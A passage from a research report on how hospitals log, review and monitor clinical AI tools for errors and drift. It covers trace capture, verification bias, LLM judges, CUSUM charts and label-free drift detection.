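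Recomputing is less dependable for a language model. In San Diego, the model answered each question several times, and all its answers agreed for 83.6% of patient-question pairs. When the question was whether the patient had already left hospital, at least one answer differed for 36.6% of patients. An investigator who reruns the insulin question might get 10 units and never see the error. Even if the answer is 20 units again, the new trace may differ from the one from the original run.

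Once the vendor retires the model version, the hospital can't rerun it. Kishore and Navaneethan warn that vendors update models silently, so an investigator may rerun a different model under the same name. The hospital's own data also change as laboratories correct results and committees revise protocols. For a rented model, the hospital should store the trace, the retrieved text and the tool results at the time of use. If the hospital has a copy of the model, it can compute embeddings and attribution maps later. An investigator with an open case should finish the reruns before the vendor retires the version.

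### How much to capture

A hospital can limit which detailed artifacts it saves in the same ways as whole records, by sampling or by risk. Only continuous capture, which saves every trace, is sure to include the trace behind a particular error. Suppose the insulin assistant gives 2,000 answers a day, two of them with a wrong dose. A 1% random sample would include a wrong dose about once every 50 days. The sample would still help estimate how often the search step picks the wrong protocol.

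A risk trigger could save the trace of every answer about insulin, blood thinners or opioids. That would cover every wrong insulin dose but miss errors with any drug not on the list. A trigger based on low confidence would miss errors the model made with high confidence. Capturing more after an update makes sense because new faults are likely then and the new version is still available for reruns.

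The weakness of both sampling and triggers is that the software selects what to save before anyone knows that an answer was wrong. One remedy is to keep every trace for, say, 90 days, and then delete all except a random sample and those linked to an incident, unless the law requires keeping them longer. An overnight fall in blood sugar would be noticed within that time, though a missed cancer might not. Document identifiers and tool calls are short enough to keep for every use.

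### Obstacles, and who can log what

Text takes relatively little storage. A trace of 2,000 words takes about 12 kilobytes, so 10,000 traces a day would need about 120 megabytes. Heatmaps and copies of documents take more, though storing pointers instead of copies saves space. The volume grows faster with AI agents, which may call several models and tools to answer one question.

Patient privacy is harder to protect in internal states than in structured fields. Software can replace a name in a structured field with a code, but a trace may contain a description such as "the retired head teacher whose husband died in March" in running text. Attackers can sometimes recover the original text from embeddings, even though embeddings look anonymous. Noori and colleagues recommend the same protections as for health records, including role-based access and a record of who reads the log.

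Traces also add to vendors' worries about copying, because a rival could use them to reconstruct a product's prompts and tool calls. Linzmayer and Elhadad could study only the visible answers of GPT-5.4 because, they note, the leading providers withhold full traces from customers. As a compromise, the provider could store each trace under the hospital's run identifier and release it if there is an incident.

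Who can log a state depends on where the model runs and who built the software around it.

| Internal state | Hospital runs the model itself | Hospital builds a tool on a rented model | Hospital buys a finished product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version, prompt, settings | Hospital | Hospital, except for changes the model's maker does not announce | Developer |
| Retrieved documents, tool calls, memory | Hospital | Hospital | Developer |
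| Full reasoning trace | Hospital | Model's maker | Model's maker, or the developer if it runs its own model |
| Confidence, embeddings, attribution maps | Hospital | Model's maker, unless the interface returns them | Developer, if it has access to the model |

In Bern, an example of the first arrangement, BEACON runs on machines inside the hospital, so the team could log its inputs, its outputs and the importance of each variable. A hospital that built the insulin assistant on a rented model could still tell whether an error came from retrieval or calculation, because both steps run in its own software. If it had bought the assistant as a finished product, it would have to ask the developer which protocol the model had read.

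## How does an output come to be recorded as an error?

The event log records the insulin assistant's answer of 20 units like any other output, so someone has to compare it with the hospital's kidney protocol to see that it is wrong. Most outputs are harder to check than a dose. To find errors in them, a hospital can look at what happened to the patient later, at a specialist's final report, or at how staff reacted to the output. It can also ask experts to review a sample, or have a second model judge the first. Each of these methods misses some errors and marks some correct outputs as wrong.

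### Later outcomes and missing tests

The obvious way to check a risk score is to see whether the event it predicts happens, but this takes time. Staff can check a deterioration alert within a day or so, but a cancer missed on a scan may take years to come to light, and by then the developer may have replaced the model. The hospital also has to decide how long to wait. If a patient collapses ten hours after a low score, the score counts as an error under a 12-hour window but not under an eight-hour one.

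Some outcomes never reach the log because another hospital holds the record. If the hospital keeping the log treats "no event recorded" as "no event", it will count a wrong low score as correct. Recording the outcome as unknown is safer.

Often, the information needed to tell whether an output was wrong would come from a test that nobody ordered. In *Multi-Site Real-World Performance of Commercial AI for Pulmonary and Incidental Pulmonary Embolism*, Mansuri, Chavoshi and colleagues (2026) studied two tools from the company Aidoc at an American health system with 17 facilities. One tool looks for blood clots in the lungs on scans ordered for other reasons. The study covered 28,226 patients, but only 1,225 had a dedicated clot scan within the next 30 days.

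Verification bias arises when doctors mostly test the patients whom the model flagged. In a hypothetical example, 10,000 patients have a scan and 100 of them have a clot. The model flags 100 patients, 70 of them correctly. Every flagged patient gets a confirming test, but only one in ten of the others does.

| | All patients | Tested patients only |
|---|---|---|
| Clots the tool flagged | 70 | 70 |
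| Clots the tool missed | 30 | 3 |
| Sensitivity | 70% | 96% |

The tool looks far better than it is because 27 of its 30 misses are among patients whom nobody tested. If the unflagged patients who were tested were chosen at random, each represents ten unflagged patients, so the three misses found count as 30 and the corrected sensitivity is 70%. This estimate is imprecise because it rests on only three misses. It would have been 88% if the tests had happened to find one missed clot, and 54% if they had found six.

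*Design-Based Validation Method of EHR Algorithms to Address Partial Verification Bias* (2026) tested this kind of correction in 162 simulated scenarios, in which reviewers checked every flagged patient and a random sample of the rest. Ignoring the unequal checking rates caused substantial bias, and allowing for them removed nearly all of it. The method depends on random or nearly random selection. *Correcting for partial verification bias in diagnostic accuracy studies* (2025) treats the untested patients as missing data and singles out cases where testing depends only on the model's result and recorded facts such as age. If doctors choose whom to test based on impressions they never write down, the hospital can't calculate the right weights.

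Missing tests can also make a model look worse than it is. Suppose doctors cancel a blood test after an alert that the result is almost certain to be normal. The data then lack the result that would have proved the alert right, and the remaining results come mostly from patients whose results were hard to predict. In the simulations of *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates* (2022), this effect cut the model's apparent ability to tell patients apart by up to 20%. The paper proposes adding some randomness to which alerts are sent, so that analysts can weight the available results to correct for the missing ones. An alert can also lead to treatment that prevents the predicted event, which makes a correct alert look false.

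### The specialist's final report

An AI image reader usually gives its result before a radiologist writes the final report. Because that report is available for every scan within hours, it is the usual ground truth for these tools. Mansuri and colleagues used it to assess Aidoc's other tool, which reads dedicated clot scans. They found a sensitivity of 86.8% on 30,678 scans, compared with 94.9% in the tests behind the tool's FDA clearance, but they warn that the two figures come from different kinds of patients and perhaps different software versions.

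Reports are not always clear enough to check the tool's output against. Mansuri and colleagues left out 9,812 of their 40,490 scans, or 24%, because the report was uncertain about a clot or described the scan as inadequate. Such scans are probably harder for the tool too, so the measured sensitivity may be too high.

The radiologist may also have seen the AI's result before writing the report. *A Multi-agent Large Language Model Framework to Automatically Assess Performance* (Flanders, Peng and colleagues, 2025) studied a Viz.ai tool that looks for bleeding in the brain, using 29,766 head scans from 14 hospitals. The radiologists had the tool's output while they were dictating. A radiologist who trusted a false flag could have reported a bleed that wasn't there, and the flag would then have counted as correct. This is called incorporation bias, because the ground truth incorporates the output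 it is supposed to check. A hospital can measure it by having a second radiologist read a sample of scans without the AI. Asking radiologists to grade each AI result as they work would be more direct, but Flanders and colleagues note that radiologists often resist this and comply poorly.

Reading 30,000 reports by hand would take too long, so both teams used language models to extract the diagnosis from each report, but these models also make mistakes. In the brain study, the instructions to the models did not define "intracranial" precisely enough, and the models often classed scalp swelling as bleeding inside the skull.

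*Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations* (2025) examines how a language model's mistakes in labelling reports distort the measured accuracy of the tool under test. The effect is large when the condition is rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 scans show a bleed and the tool finds 45 of them, a sensitivity of 90%. If the language model misreads ten of the 950 normal reports as showing bleeds, and the tool correctly did not flag those scans, they count as ten more misses. The measured sensitivity falls to 45 out of 60, or 75%, although the language model misread only about 1% of the normal reports.

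### Overrides, edits and feedback

Staff reactions are the fastest evidence of an error, but an output that staff reject may still have been right. In the tetanus pilot in Ho Chi Minh City, clinicians commented on about a third of the records. Noori and colleagues examined one patient whose disease became severe, which in tetanus means that heart rate and blood pressure become unstable. The study doctor had confirmed eight alerts as showing severe disease. Five others, which the doctor had dismissed or marked as uncertain, came within the six hours before the disease became severe.

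The patient's heart rate was 137 beats per minute in the five doubted alerts, 142 in the confirmed ones, and 126 in false alarms more than six hours from the onset of severe disease. The doubted alerts therefore looked more like true warnings than false ones. If the hospital had filed every dismissal as an error, its error log would have included alerts that were probably right. Five alerts in one patient can't show how often this happens, and some may have preceded the onset by coincidence. The comparison does avoid incorporation bias, because the ward staff who recorded the onset did not know about the alerts.

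A clinician's acceptance of an output is also weak evidence that the output was correct. In *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review*, pharmacists received warnings about 77 prescriptions and overrode 11. By a reference standard, ten of the overrides were right, but five of the 66 accepted warnings were about prescriptions that had no problems. A log that counted overrides as errors would have included only ten of the 15 false alarms, along with one correct warning.

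Staff override alerts for many reasons. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* lists duplicate messages, known exceptions and bad timing among them. Staff may also accept outputs they doubt. In *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, 21 of 65 radiologists said they worried about their legal position when they overrode the AI. An override button that prompts staff for a reason makes the record much more useful, provided the list of reasons is short.

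Most users give no feedback. Stanford's hospitals have a language model called ChatEHR that answers questions about a patient's record. *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) reports that only about 5% of ChatEHR's users rate its answers. For summaries of a patient's history, 72.6% of the ratings were positive, but an automatic check of 719 summaries found that half contained two or more claims that the record contradicted or did not support. Users either did not notice many of those claims or considered them unimportant.

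When an AI scribe drafts a note from a recorded consultation, the doctor's edits provide feedback without extra work. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports the scribe vendor's editing figures for a 2024 pilot at the University of California, Davis. The average share of words changed ranged from 1.9% for one doctor to 69.3% for another. Much of that range is presumably a matter of style. Doctors left 143 of 960 notes unedited, and the figures can't show whether those notes were perfect or the doctors didn't read them.

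### How many outputs to review

Expert review of a random sample includes outputs that nobody complained about, but serious errors may be too rare to appear in it. Suppose a hospital reviews 300 outputs and finds no errors. If the true error rate were 1%, the chance of that result would be 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5%. The hospital can therefore rule out rates above about 1% with 95% confidence, but not lower ones. At a 1% error rate, an assistant that gives 2,000 answers a day would give 20 wrong answers daily.

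As a rule of thumb, the upper limit on the error rate is 3 divided by the number of error-free reviews. By the same arithmetic, the chance of seeing an error that occurs once in 1,000 outputs at least once in n reviews is 1 − 0.999ⁿ.

| Outputs reviewed | Highest likely error rate if reviewers find none | Chance of seeing a one-in-1,000 error |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 10% |
| 300 | 1% | 26% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 63% |
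| 3,000 | 0.1% | 95% |

These figures assume that reviewers recognise every error they see. If they recognise only half, the hospital needs about 6,000 reviews for the same 95% chance. The hospital can sensibly review more of the dangerous outputs, such as insulin doses, but it then has to weight the results before estimating an overall error rate, as with the untested clot patients.

Doctors in the UC Davis pilot reviewed 356 of the 7,545 notes that the scribe had drafted, usually on the same day, using a form that took a median of 38 seconds to fill in. They found that 19 notes (5.3%) contained an error that could cause serious harm if nobody corrected it. If the sample was typical, about 400 of all the drafts had such an error. It may not have been typical, since the doctors were volunteers and most reviewed fewer notes than the 20 requested. They also judged notes of their own consultations,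 and a doctor who has forgotten a patient's remark won't notice that the note lacks it.

Thorough review takes doctors a long time. *Artificial Authority*, a review of AI judges in healthcare, cites a study in which doctors took about ten minutes to assess each summary of a patient's record and a language model took 22 seconds. At those rates, 3,000 reviews would take a doctor 500 hours and the model about 18.

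### Asking a model to judge

The simplest automatic check is to ask the same model again. The sepsis-reporting model in San Diego answered each question seven times, and Noori and colleagues measured how many of the 21 possible pairs of answers matched. If six answers are the same and one differs, 15 of the 21 pairs match, or 71%. Average agreement was 95.4%. It was 100% for whether the patient was pregnant and 98.9% for whether the patient had refused treatment, which the notes usually state. It fell to 88.4% for severe sepsis and 86.4% for infection, where the model had to interpret what doctors had written.

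If two answers to the same yes-or-no question differ, one must be wrong, so disagreement is a good reason to send a case to a person. Agreement is much weaker evidence that the answers are correct, because all seven come from one model reading the same notes, and a gap in its training or a mistake in the notes affects them all. For example, an insulin assistant that has retrieved the wrong protocol may answer "20 units" all seven times. The pilot reported how consistent the answers were, but not how many were correct.

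A different model can act as a judge by comparing an output with the patient's record or a transcript. This works well for some narrow tasks. In *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge*, a judge sorted AI answers to questions from surgical patients into four categories and matched doctors 93.1% of the time. Judges are worse at noticing that an answer is incomplete. In *Prompting Strategies for Readability Alignment*, a judge and a senior eye doctor agreed on the accuracy of answers with a kappa of 0.79 and on their completeness with a kappa of 0.44, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

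Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested eight designs of LLM judge on pairs of clinical notes that differed by one error. The judges scored 0.79 to 0.94 at telling the flawed note from the clean one when the error was added or altered text, but only 0.50 to 0.63 when it was a missing fact. A score of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. A missing allergy, unlike an invented drug, leaves no text in the note for the judge to check. Detection improved when the judge first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. Even then, the better of two methods found only 36.9% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 6.2% of clean notes.

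ChatEHR's automatic check has the same gap. It looks for evidence to support each claim in a summary, so it can't count a drug that the summary left out. It's unclear whether people are better at catching omissions. Fox and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors caught them about as often as other errors, but *For the record*, a review of AI note-taking, concludes that omissions may be especially hard for doctors to spot. Using a clinician's older note as the reference doesn't solve the problem. Fox and colleagues compared 98 such notes with their transcripts and found at least one material discrepancy in every note.

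The judge's instructions can matter more than which model does the judging. In the companion study *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial scribes, which produced 565 notes. One model proposed possible errors, two others tried to refute each one, and a third settled disagreements. At least one error survived in 31.3% of the notes. The scribes had no patient record to consult. A record might have prevented invented names, sexes and dates, and excluding those errors lowers the figure to 24.8%.

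Fox and colleagues then had a model review 1,295 of the possible errors under two instructions, changing nothing else. The model upheld 9.3% when told to reject any error it could defensibly refute, and 79.0% when told to keep anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected. The share of notes with an error rose from 28% to 97%.

Two clinicians judged 46 possible errors between them, without knowing which ones the models had upheld. They called 45 genuine, including all 13 that the models had rejected. This does not settle which standard was right, because the models may have been too strict or the clinicians may have tended to accept whatever had been flagged. Including unflagged passages in the review would help distinguish these explanations.

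Whoever judges an output also needs to be independent of the product. In August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI, which requests comments and is not binding. According to *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), an account by Innolitics, a consultancy that advises device makers, the agency would expect those who grade a device's outputs to be independent of both the device's developer and the underlying model's maker, even when the grader is a language model.

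### Error rates for clinical language models

Published error rates differ so much partly because studies count different things. *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* found that a scribe with a camera got 46 of 2,160 data points wrong in simulated medication histories, or 2%. This rate can't be compared directly with one note in three, because if each fact in a note has a 2% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, a note with 50 facts has a 64% chance of containing at least one error. *Ambient AI in primary care* relied on what British family doctors reported in a survey.

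| Source | What was checked | Who or what judged it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taylor and colleagues | 356 scribe drafts | The doctors who saw the patients | Omissions in 18%, invented content in 11.5% |
| Fox and colleagues | 565 scribe notes | Models with strict instructions | At least one error in 31.3% |
| Fox and colleagues | 115 of the same notes | A model with lenient instructions | At least one error in 97% |
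| Shah and colleagues | 719 summaries of patient records | Automatic check against the record | 2.33 unsupported claims per summary |
| *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* | 2,160 data points | Comparison with a person's record | 2% wrong |
| *Ambient AI in primary care* | Notes in everyday use | Survey of 141 doctors who use scribes | 44% find errors in 10–30% of documentation |

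None of these figures is the error rate of clinical language models in general. A hospital can compare its own rate over time or between products only if the reviewers, the instructions and the unit of counting stay the same. A hospital that changes its judge model should run the old and new judges on the same outputs for a while. Otherwise, if the new judge is stricter, the hospital may wrongly conclude that the AI scribe has become less accurate.

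### A classification for the error log

An entry marked only "wrong" is of little use to whoever has to fix the problem. It should also give the error's type, severity and cause, whether anyone acted on the output, and the grounds for the judgement. The table gives these details for the silent alert, the insulin answer (supposing the doctor noticed the mistake) and a real draft from UC Davis.

| Field | Choices | Silent alert | Insulin answer | UC Davis draft |
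|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type | Scores and scans: miss, false alarm, no output. Text: omission, invention, wrong detail, misplaced text | Miss | Wrong detail | Wrongly said the patient was on methadone: invention or wrong detail |
| Severity if nobody corrects it | 0 (negligible) to 5 (serious and imminent) | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Cause | Input, retrieval or tool, model, local setting, delivery, unknown | Input: old blood tests | Retrieval: wrong protocol | Unknown |
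| Action | Not seen, ignored, corrected, acted on, unknown | No page for staff to see | Corrected: doctor gave 10 units | Unknown |
| Grounds | Outcome, specialist's report, staff reaction, expert review, model judge | Outcome: septic shock | Expert review: kidney protocol | Expert review by the treating doctor |

The severity scale comes from Taylor and colleagues, who rated each error by the harm it could do if nobody corrected it. The insulin answer therefore deserves a 5 even though the doctor caught it, because the next doctor might not. Ratings also need written criteria. When Fox and colleagues had two models grade the importance of details without written criteria, the models' agreement was barely better than chance, with a kappa of 0.18. A different pair of models, given written criteria, reached 0.66.

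The type and severity fields also separate errors that an average would combine. Aidoc's tool for dedicated clot scans found 99.3% of the large clots that straddle the main artery to the lungs, but only 72.9% of those in the smallest branches. A log that counted all missed clots together would not show whether the tool had begun to miss the large ones.

The action field is often the hardest to fill in, because the evidence is in other parts of the hospital's records. Stanford tracks the action for some of ChatEHR's automatic tasks. When the system suggests that a patient may be suitable for hospice care and a clinician agrees, the team checks whether a referral follows. It does for 20% of these patients. For a drafted note, the hospital needs to keep both the draft and the signed version, because an error left in the signed note can mislead the next doctor who reads it.

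Some outputs cannot be judged right or wrong immediately. The five doubted tetanus alerts should have been recorded as "disputed" until the patient's disease became severe or a set period passed. If the error log is write-once, as MedLog is, the hospital can later count how often its staff dismissed an alert that turned out to be right.

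## How is a fall in accuracy detected automatically?

With an error log, software can count the errors each week and alert staff when there are too many. This requires ground truth, which often comes late or not at all. Other methods look for signs that the model's accuracy has probably fallen, without using ground truth. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) treats a change in patients' data and a change in the model's performance as separate hypotheses to test. Either can happen without the other, so staff need to know which one an alarm refers to.

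### Control charts and CUSUM

A model's weekly error rate varies by chance even if the model stays the same. A control chart plots the rate and raises an alarm when it passes a limit, usually set three standard deviations above the expected level. (The standard deviation measures how much a figure typically varies.) Suppose 5% of an AI scribe's drafts contain a serious error, and doctors check 200 random drafts a week. The standard deviation is then about 1.5 percentage points, and the limit is about 9.6%. Error rates of 5, 6, 8 and 9% over four weeks would not raise an alarm, because none passes the limit.

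CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, is better at finding a small rise that lasts. It keeps a running total S, which it updates each week:

S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + x(t) − expected rate − slack)

Here x(t) is the error rate in week t. The slack is a small allowance for chance variation, and an alarm goes off when S passes a threshold. With an expected rate of 5%, a slack of 1 point and a threshold of 4 points, the scribe's four weeks look like this:

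| Week | Error rate | Rate minus 5% and 1 point of slack | Running total S | Alarm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | −1 | 0 | No |
| 2 | 6% | 0 | 0 | No |
| 3 | 8% | +2 | 2 | No |
| 4 | 9% | +3 | 5 | Yes |

The total never goes below zero, so a long run of good weeks can't hide a later rise.

The slack and the threshold determine how often false alarms occur and how long a real alarm takes. According to *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Data Drift Monitoring using Statistical Process Control* (2024), people often set the slack at half a standard deviation and the threshold at four standard deviations. The scribe's threshold of 4 points is lower than that and would produce a false alarm about once every two and a half years. A threshold of 6 points would make false alarms several times rarer, and the real alarm would come in week five if the error rate stayed at 9%.

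Both charts are reliable only if the hospital judges errors the same way every week and using the model doesn't change the outcomes it predicts. The second condition fails whenever an alert leads to effective treatment. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* gives the example of a model that predicts who will catch HIV, so that doctors can offer them preventive drugs. The more infections the drugs prevent, the more of the model's correct predictions count as false positives, so a CUSUM of its errors could sound an alarm because the programme is succeeding. The hospital could withhold the model's output for a random group of patients and measure accuracy on them, but this becomes hard to justify once the output is part of normal care.

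### Four ways to watch a model without ground truth

Label-free methods can raise an alarm within days, even when the true outcomes take years to appear. Each method depends on an assumption that the hospital can't check without some ground truth.

| Method | What the software compares | Assumption | A case that breaks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input test | Recent patient data with data from a period when the model worked well | Any change that matters shows up in the inputs | A storm keeps patients from their appointments, and the model has no weather data |
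| Output test | Recent scores with earlier scores | A less accurate model gives a different mix of scores | Real risk doubles in every band, but the scores stay the same |
| Confidence estimate | The model's recent confidence with its earlier confidence | Confidence still matches how often the model is right | The model is confidently wrong on images from a new scanner |
| Ensemble | The model's answer with the answers of other models | The other models make different mistakes | A bleed is too faint for any of the models to see |

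In the second case, an output test on the hypothetical deterioration model with three risk bands would have found nothing, because the number of patients in each band never changed.

### Changed inputs and outputs

The simplest input test follows one input at a time. In March 2023, laboratories at Clalit Health Services in Israel switched to a new kit that shifted the values of one blood test. Noori and colleagues report that Clalit's monitoring system detected the change this way in the middle of that year. The alarm was correct, but the shift had little effect on predictions. Even 18 months after the switch, the predicted risk would have moved by more than 1% for only about 1% of patients.

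Researchers often test many inputs together with the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares how similar patients are within each of two periods with how similar they are across the periods. If this month's patients resemble each other more than they resemble last year's, the data have changed. The MMD is a single number, so researchers can also track it with a CUSUM. *A Comprehensive Drift-Adaptive Framework for Sustaining Model Performance in COVID-19 Detection* did this with cough recordings, adding up relative changes in the MMD over time.

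Most of the early experiments used chest X-rays. In *CheXstray*, Soin (2022) simulated drift in two public collections and found that a combined measure of change broadly followed the model's accuracy. The relationship was less consistent with real drift. *Scalable Drift Monitoring in Medical Imaging AI* (2024) covered 18 months of X-rays that included the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. The system detected the change in the images, but the model got better at finding lung opacity during that change.

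*Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024) studied 239,235 X-rays from three hospital sites in Ontario. The drift test detected the arrival of COVID-19 after a delay, although the model's average AUROC hardly changed. The paper argues that hospitals should still want such an alarm because it prompts them to measure accuracy again. This is sensible if ground truth is expensive, because the hospital pays for expert review only when the test detects a change.

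The largest recent experiment on hospital records comes from Toronto. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* (Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) used the records of 143,049 patients at seven hospitals between 2010 and 2020. The researchers trained a model to predict death in hospital within two weeks. To detect changes in the data, they ran two groups of patients through a model and compared the outputs using the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a measure of how much two distributions differ. They chose this combination because it had been the best at detecting artificial changes to the data.

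| Change | Did the test detect it? |
|---|---|
| More patients from nursing homes or other acute hospitals | Yes |
| A different mix of men and women | No |
| Moving a model from community to academic hospitals | Yes |
| Moving a model from academic to community hospitals | No |
| A more sensitive troponin test (for heart damage) at two hospitals | No |
| Fewer BNP or D-dimer blood tests at one hospital | Yes |
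| The COVID-19 pandemic | Only in April 2020, not over the whole period |

The detected changes often came with large falls in accuracy for some patients. After the change in BNP testing, AUROC fell by 0.26 for patients with diseases of the nervous system and by 0.12 for those with respiratory disease. The test missed the pandemic when it pooled all the months but detected it with a 14-day moving window. This suggests hospitals should run such tests on short periods as well as long ones.

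Subasri and colleagues also used the alarms to decide when to retrain the model, and report that this raised AUROC by 0.44 during the pandemic compared with not retraining. That figure is hard to believe, because even if the retrained model were perfect, the old one would have scored at most 0.56, close to guessing. Their finding that retraining after an alarm worked better than retraining on a fixed schedule is more plausible, though they tuned the schedule and the alarm on past data.

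In another recent experiment, *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026) ran two commercial chest X-ray products on stored images at two NHS trusts and applied CUSUM to the outputs. For each finding, such as a mass in the chest, they estimated how likely the product was to report it in a patient of a given age and sex. Each new X-ray then raised or lowered a running total, by more when the output was less expected. For example, if the total is meant to detect a doubling of the odds of a positive output, and the expected chance for this patient is 10%, a positive output adds 0.60 and a negative one subtracts 0.10. If the expected chance is 50%, a positive output adds only 0.29. Adjusting for age and sex in this way prevents an alarm when the hospital simply sees more old people for a month.

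Most findings were stable over 898 X-rays at the first trust. One product signalled a rise in one finding and a fall in two others, and the second product signalled a rise in one. Neither vendor updated its product during the study, so the patients or the images may have changed in ways that age and sex don't capture. The signals could also be due to chance. This part of the study has no data from the second trust, because the platform deleted its raw data after 30 days, before the team collected them.

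### Confidence as an estimate of accuracy

If a model's confidence is well calibrated, its average confidence is an estimate of its accuracy that doesn't require anyone to check its answers. Suppose an image reader is 95% confident on 80 scans and 70% confident on 20. It should get about 76 of the first group and 14 of the second right, or 90% overall. If the next 100 scans split evenly between the two levels of confidence, the estimate falls to 82.5%.

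Methods based on this idea correct the model's confidence on past cases with known answers, then apply the correction to new cases. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026) presents one such method, MOVAL, but acknowledges that no method can work out accuracy from unlabelled data without assumptions linking past calibration to present accuracy. The paper recommends manual review when the estimated accuracy falls below an acceptable level, or when the estimated share of patients with the disease differs substantially from its past level.

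Accuracy can also be estimated from the mix of patients. Suppose a model was right for 95% of patients under 65 and 85% of older ones, and the two groups were equally large. If older patients now make up 80% of the total, the expected accuracy falls from 90% to 87%. This method is called importance weighting. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) points out that such methods commonly assume that the link between inputs and outcomes hasn't changed. In this example, the model must still be right for 85% of older patients. The paper deals with cases where the population changes and the data develop faults at the same time, which makes that assumption less likely to hold. One example is a hospital that opens a geriatric ward and installs a new laboratory system in the same month.

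### Disagreement with other models

A hospital often can't tell how confident an AI product it has bought is in its results. Stanford HAI's *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (2026) notes that nearly all techniques for estimating confidence need the training data, the model's weights or its intermediate outputs, which vendors of closed products don't share. The brief recommends instead running other models on the same scans and checking whether they agree with the product.

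*Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI* (Fang, Johnston and colleagues, 2025) describes the experiment behind the brief. The researchers trained five models on 18,370 public scans to detect bleeding in the brain. They then compared the models' answers with those of an FDA-cleared product on 2,919 scans from Stanford, 45% of which showed a bleed.

| | Product right | Product wrong | Share wrong |
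|---|---|---|---|
| All five models agreed with the product | 1,479 | 138 | 9% |
| At least one model disagreed | 848 | 454 | 35% |

Disagreement was therefore a useful warning. The 138 errors on which all the models agreed are a more serious problem, because a radiologist who saw full agreement would have been more likely to trust the wrong answer. Many of these 138 errors involved very faint bleeds or other features that looked like blood. By the study's counts, the product missed 532 of the 1,315 bleeds, and all five models also missed 117 of those. The five models learned from the same public scans, and Fang and colleagues don't know whether the product's maker used those scans too. If it did, the product and its monitors may make more of the same errors than independent models would.

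Fang and colleagues also calculated what would happen if radiologists reviewed the doubtful cases and always got them right. They adjusted the share of scans with a bleed to match different parts of a hospital.

| Scans with a bleed | Product's answer | Relative gain in accuracy | Unneeded reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | Bleed | 4.7% | 0.89% |
| 30% | No bleed | 3.4% | 1.1% |
| 15% | Bleed | 11% | 0.45% |
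| 15% | No bleed | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| 5% | Bleed | 38% | 0.14% |
| 5% | No bleed | 0.41% | 1.4% |

They consider the last row a poor trade-off because the unneeded reviews outnumber the corrections. But many hospitals would accept that row's three to four unneeded reviews for every missed bleed found, since a missed bleed can kill and a second look at a scan takes minutes.

The experiment tested warnings about single scans. Fang and colleagues suggest that a hospital could also detect drift by tracking the level of agreement over weeks or months, but they did not test this. The trend would be harder to interpret, because a new scanner could make the five monitoring models worse along with the product.

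A fall in agreement may also reflect a harmless change in the patients. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) presents D3M, a method that also tracks disagreement between models but is designed to ignore changes that don't reduce accuracy. The paper proves that D3M detects harmful changes under certain assumptions about how the data change, but the hospital cannot confirm those assumptions from unlabelled data.

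### Using a few labels to correct many guesses

A hospital can combine the two families. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) uses a few labelled outputs and many unlabelled ones in each round of monitoring. One of its case studies uses a language model to judge another model's outputs.

Suppose an LLM judge reads 2,000 of a scribe's drafts and finds errors in 6% of them. Doctors check a random 100 of those drafts and find errors in 8, while the judge found errors in 5 of the same 100. The judge's rate is therefore about 3 points too low, and the corrected estimate is 9%. If the judge and the doctors usually agree, this estimate is more precise than one based on the doctors' 100 checks alone.

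The method still works if the judge gets worse, because doctors remeasure the judge's error in each round. It fails if they check only the drafts the judge flagged, because they never see the errors it missed. This looks like the most practical approach for language models, because judges are cheap to run but unreliable on their own, as the experiments on omissions showed.

Most evidence for these methods so far comes from stored data. Fang, Subasri, Luis and their colleagues all ran their detectors on past cases. The few live studies that El Arab and colleagues found come mainly from wealthy countries and from radiology. The experiments show which changes a detector can find, but not how many alarms a busy hospital would get in a year or how many of them its staff would investigate.

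### The sex gap in Bern and the storms in New York

The MedLog pilots provide two examples from models in live use, although in both cases researchers analysed the records afterwards. In the first, BEACON, the intensive-care alert in Bern, predicted circulatory failure less well for women than for men. Noori and colleagues calculated the gap in AUROC between the sexes for successive 18-day periods and ran a CUSUM on it. The gap reached 0.311 in early February 2026, and the CUSUM rose to 0.231, just over its threshold of 0.225, before falling again.

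The paper concludes that the spike probably came from small groups of patients rather than a lasting change, and the test's design supports this. The pilot included 64 women over 114 days, or about ten in each period, and with so few patients, one or two can change the AUROC a lot. The test also measured the gap as the higher AUROC minus the lower, so chance variation in either direction counted as a gap.

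The threshold was uncertain. Noori and colleagues set it at four standard deviations, but estimated the standard deviation from only the first two periods. With two values, a 95% confidence interval for the standard deviation runs from less than half the estimate to about 32 times it. A CUSUM also measures change from a baseline. If BEACON had performed worse for women by the same amount throughout, the chart would not have signalled a problem, so a hospital needs to check the size of the gap separately.

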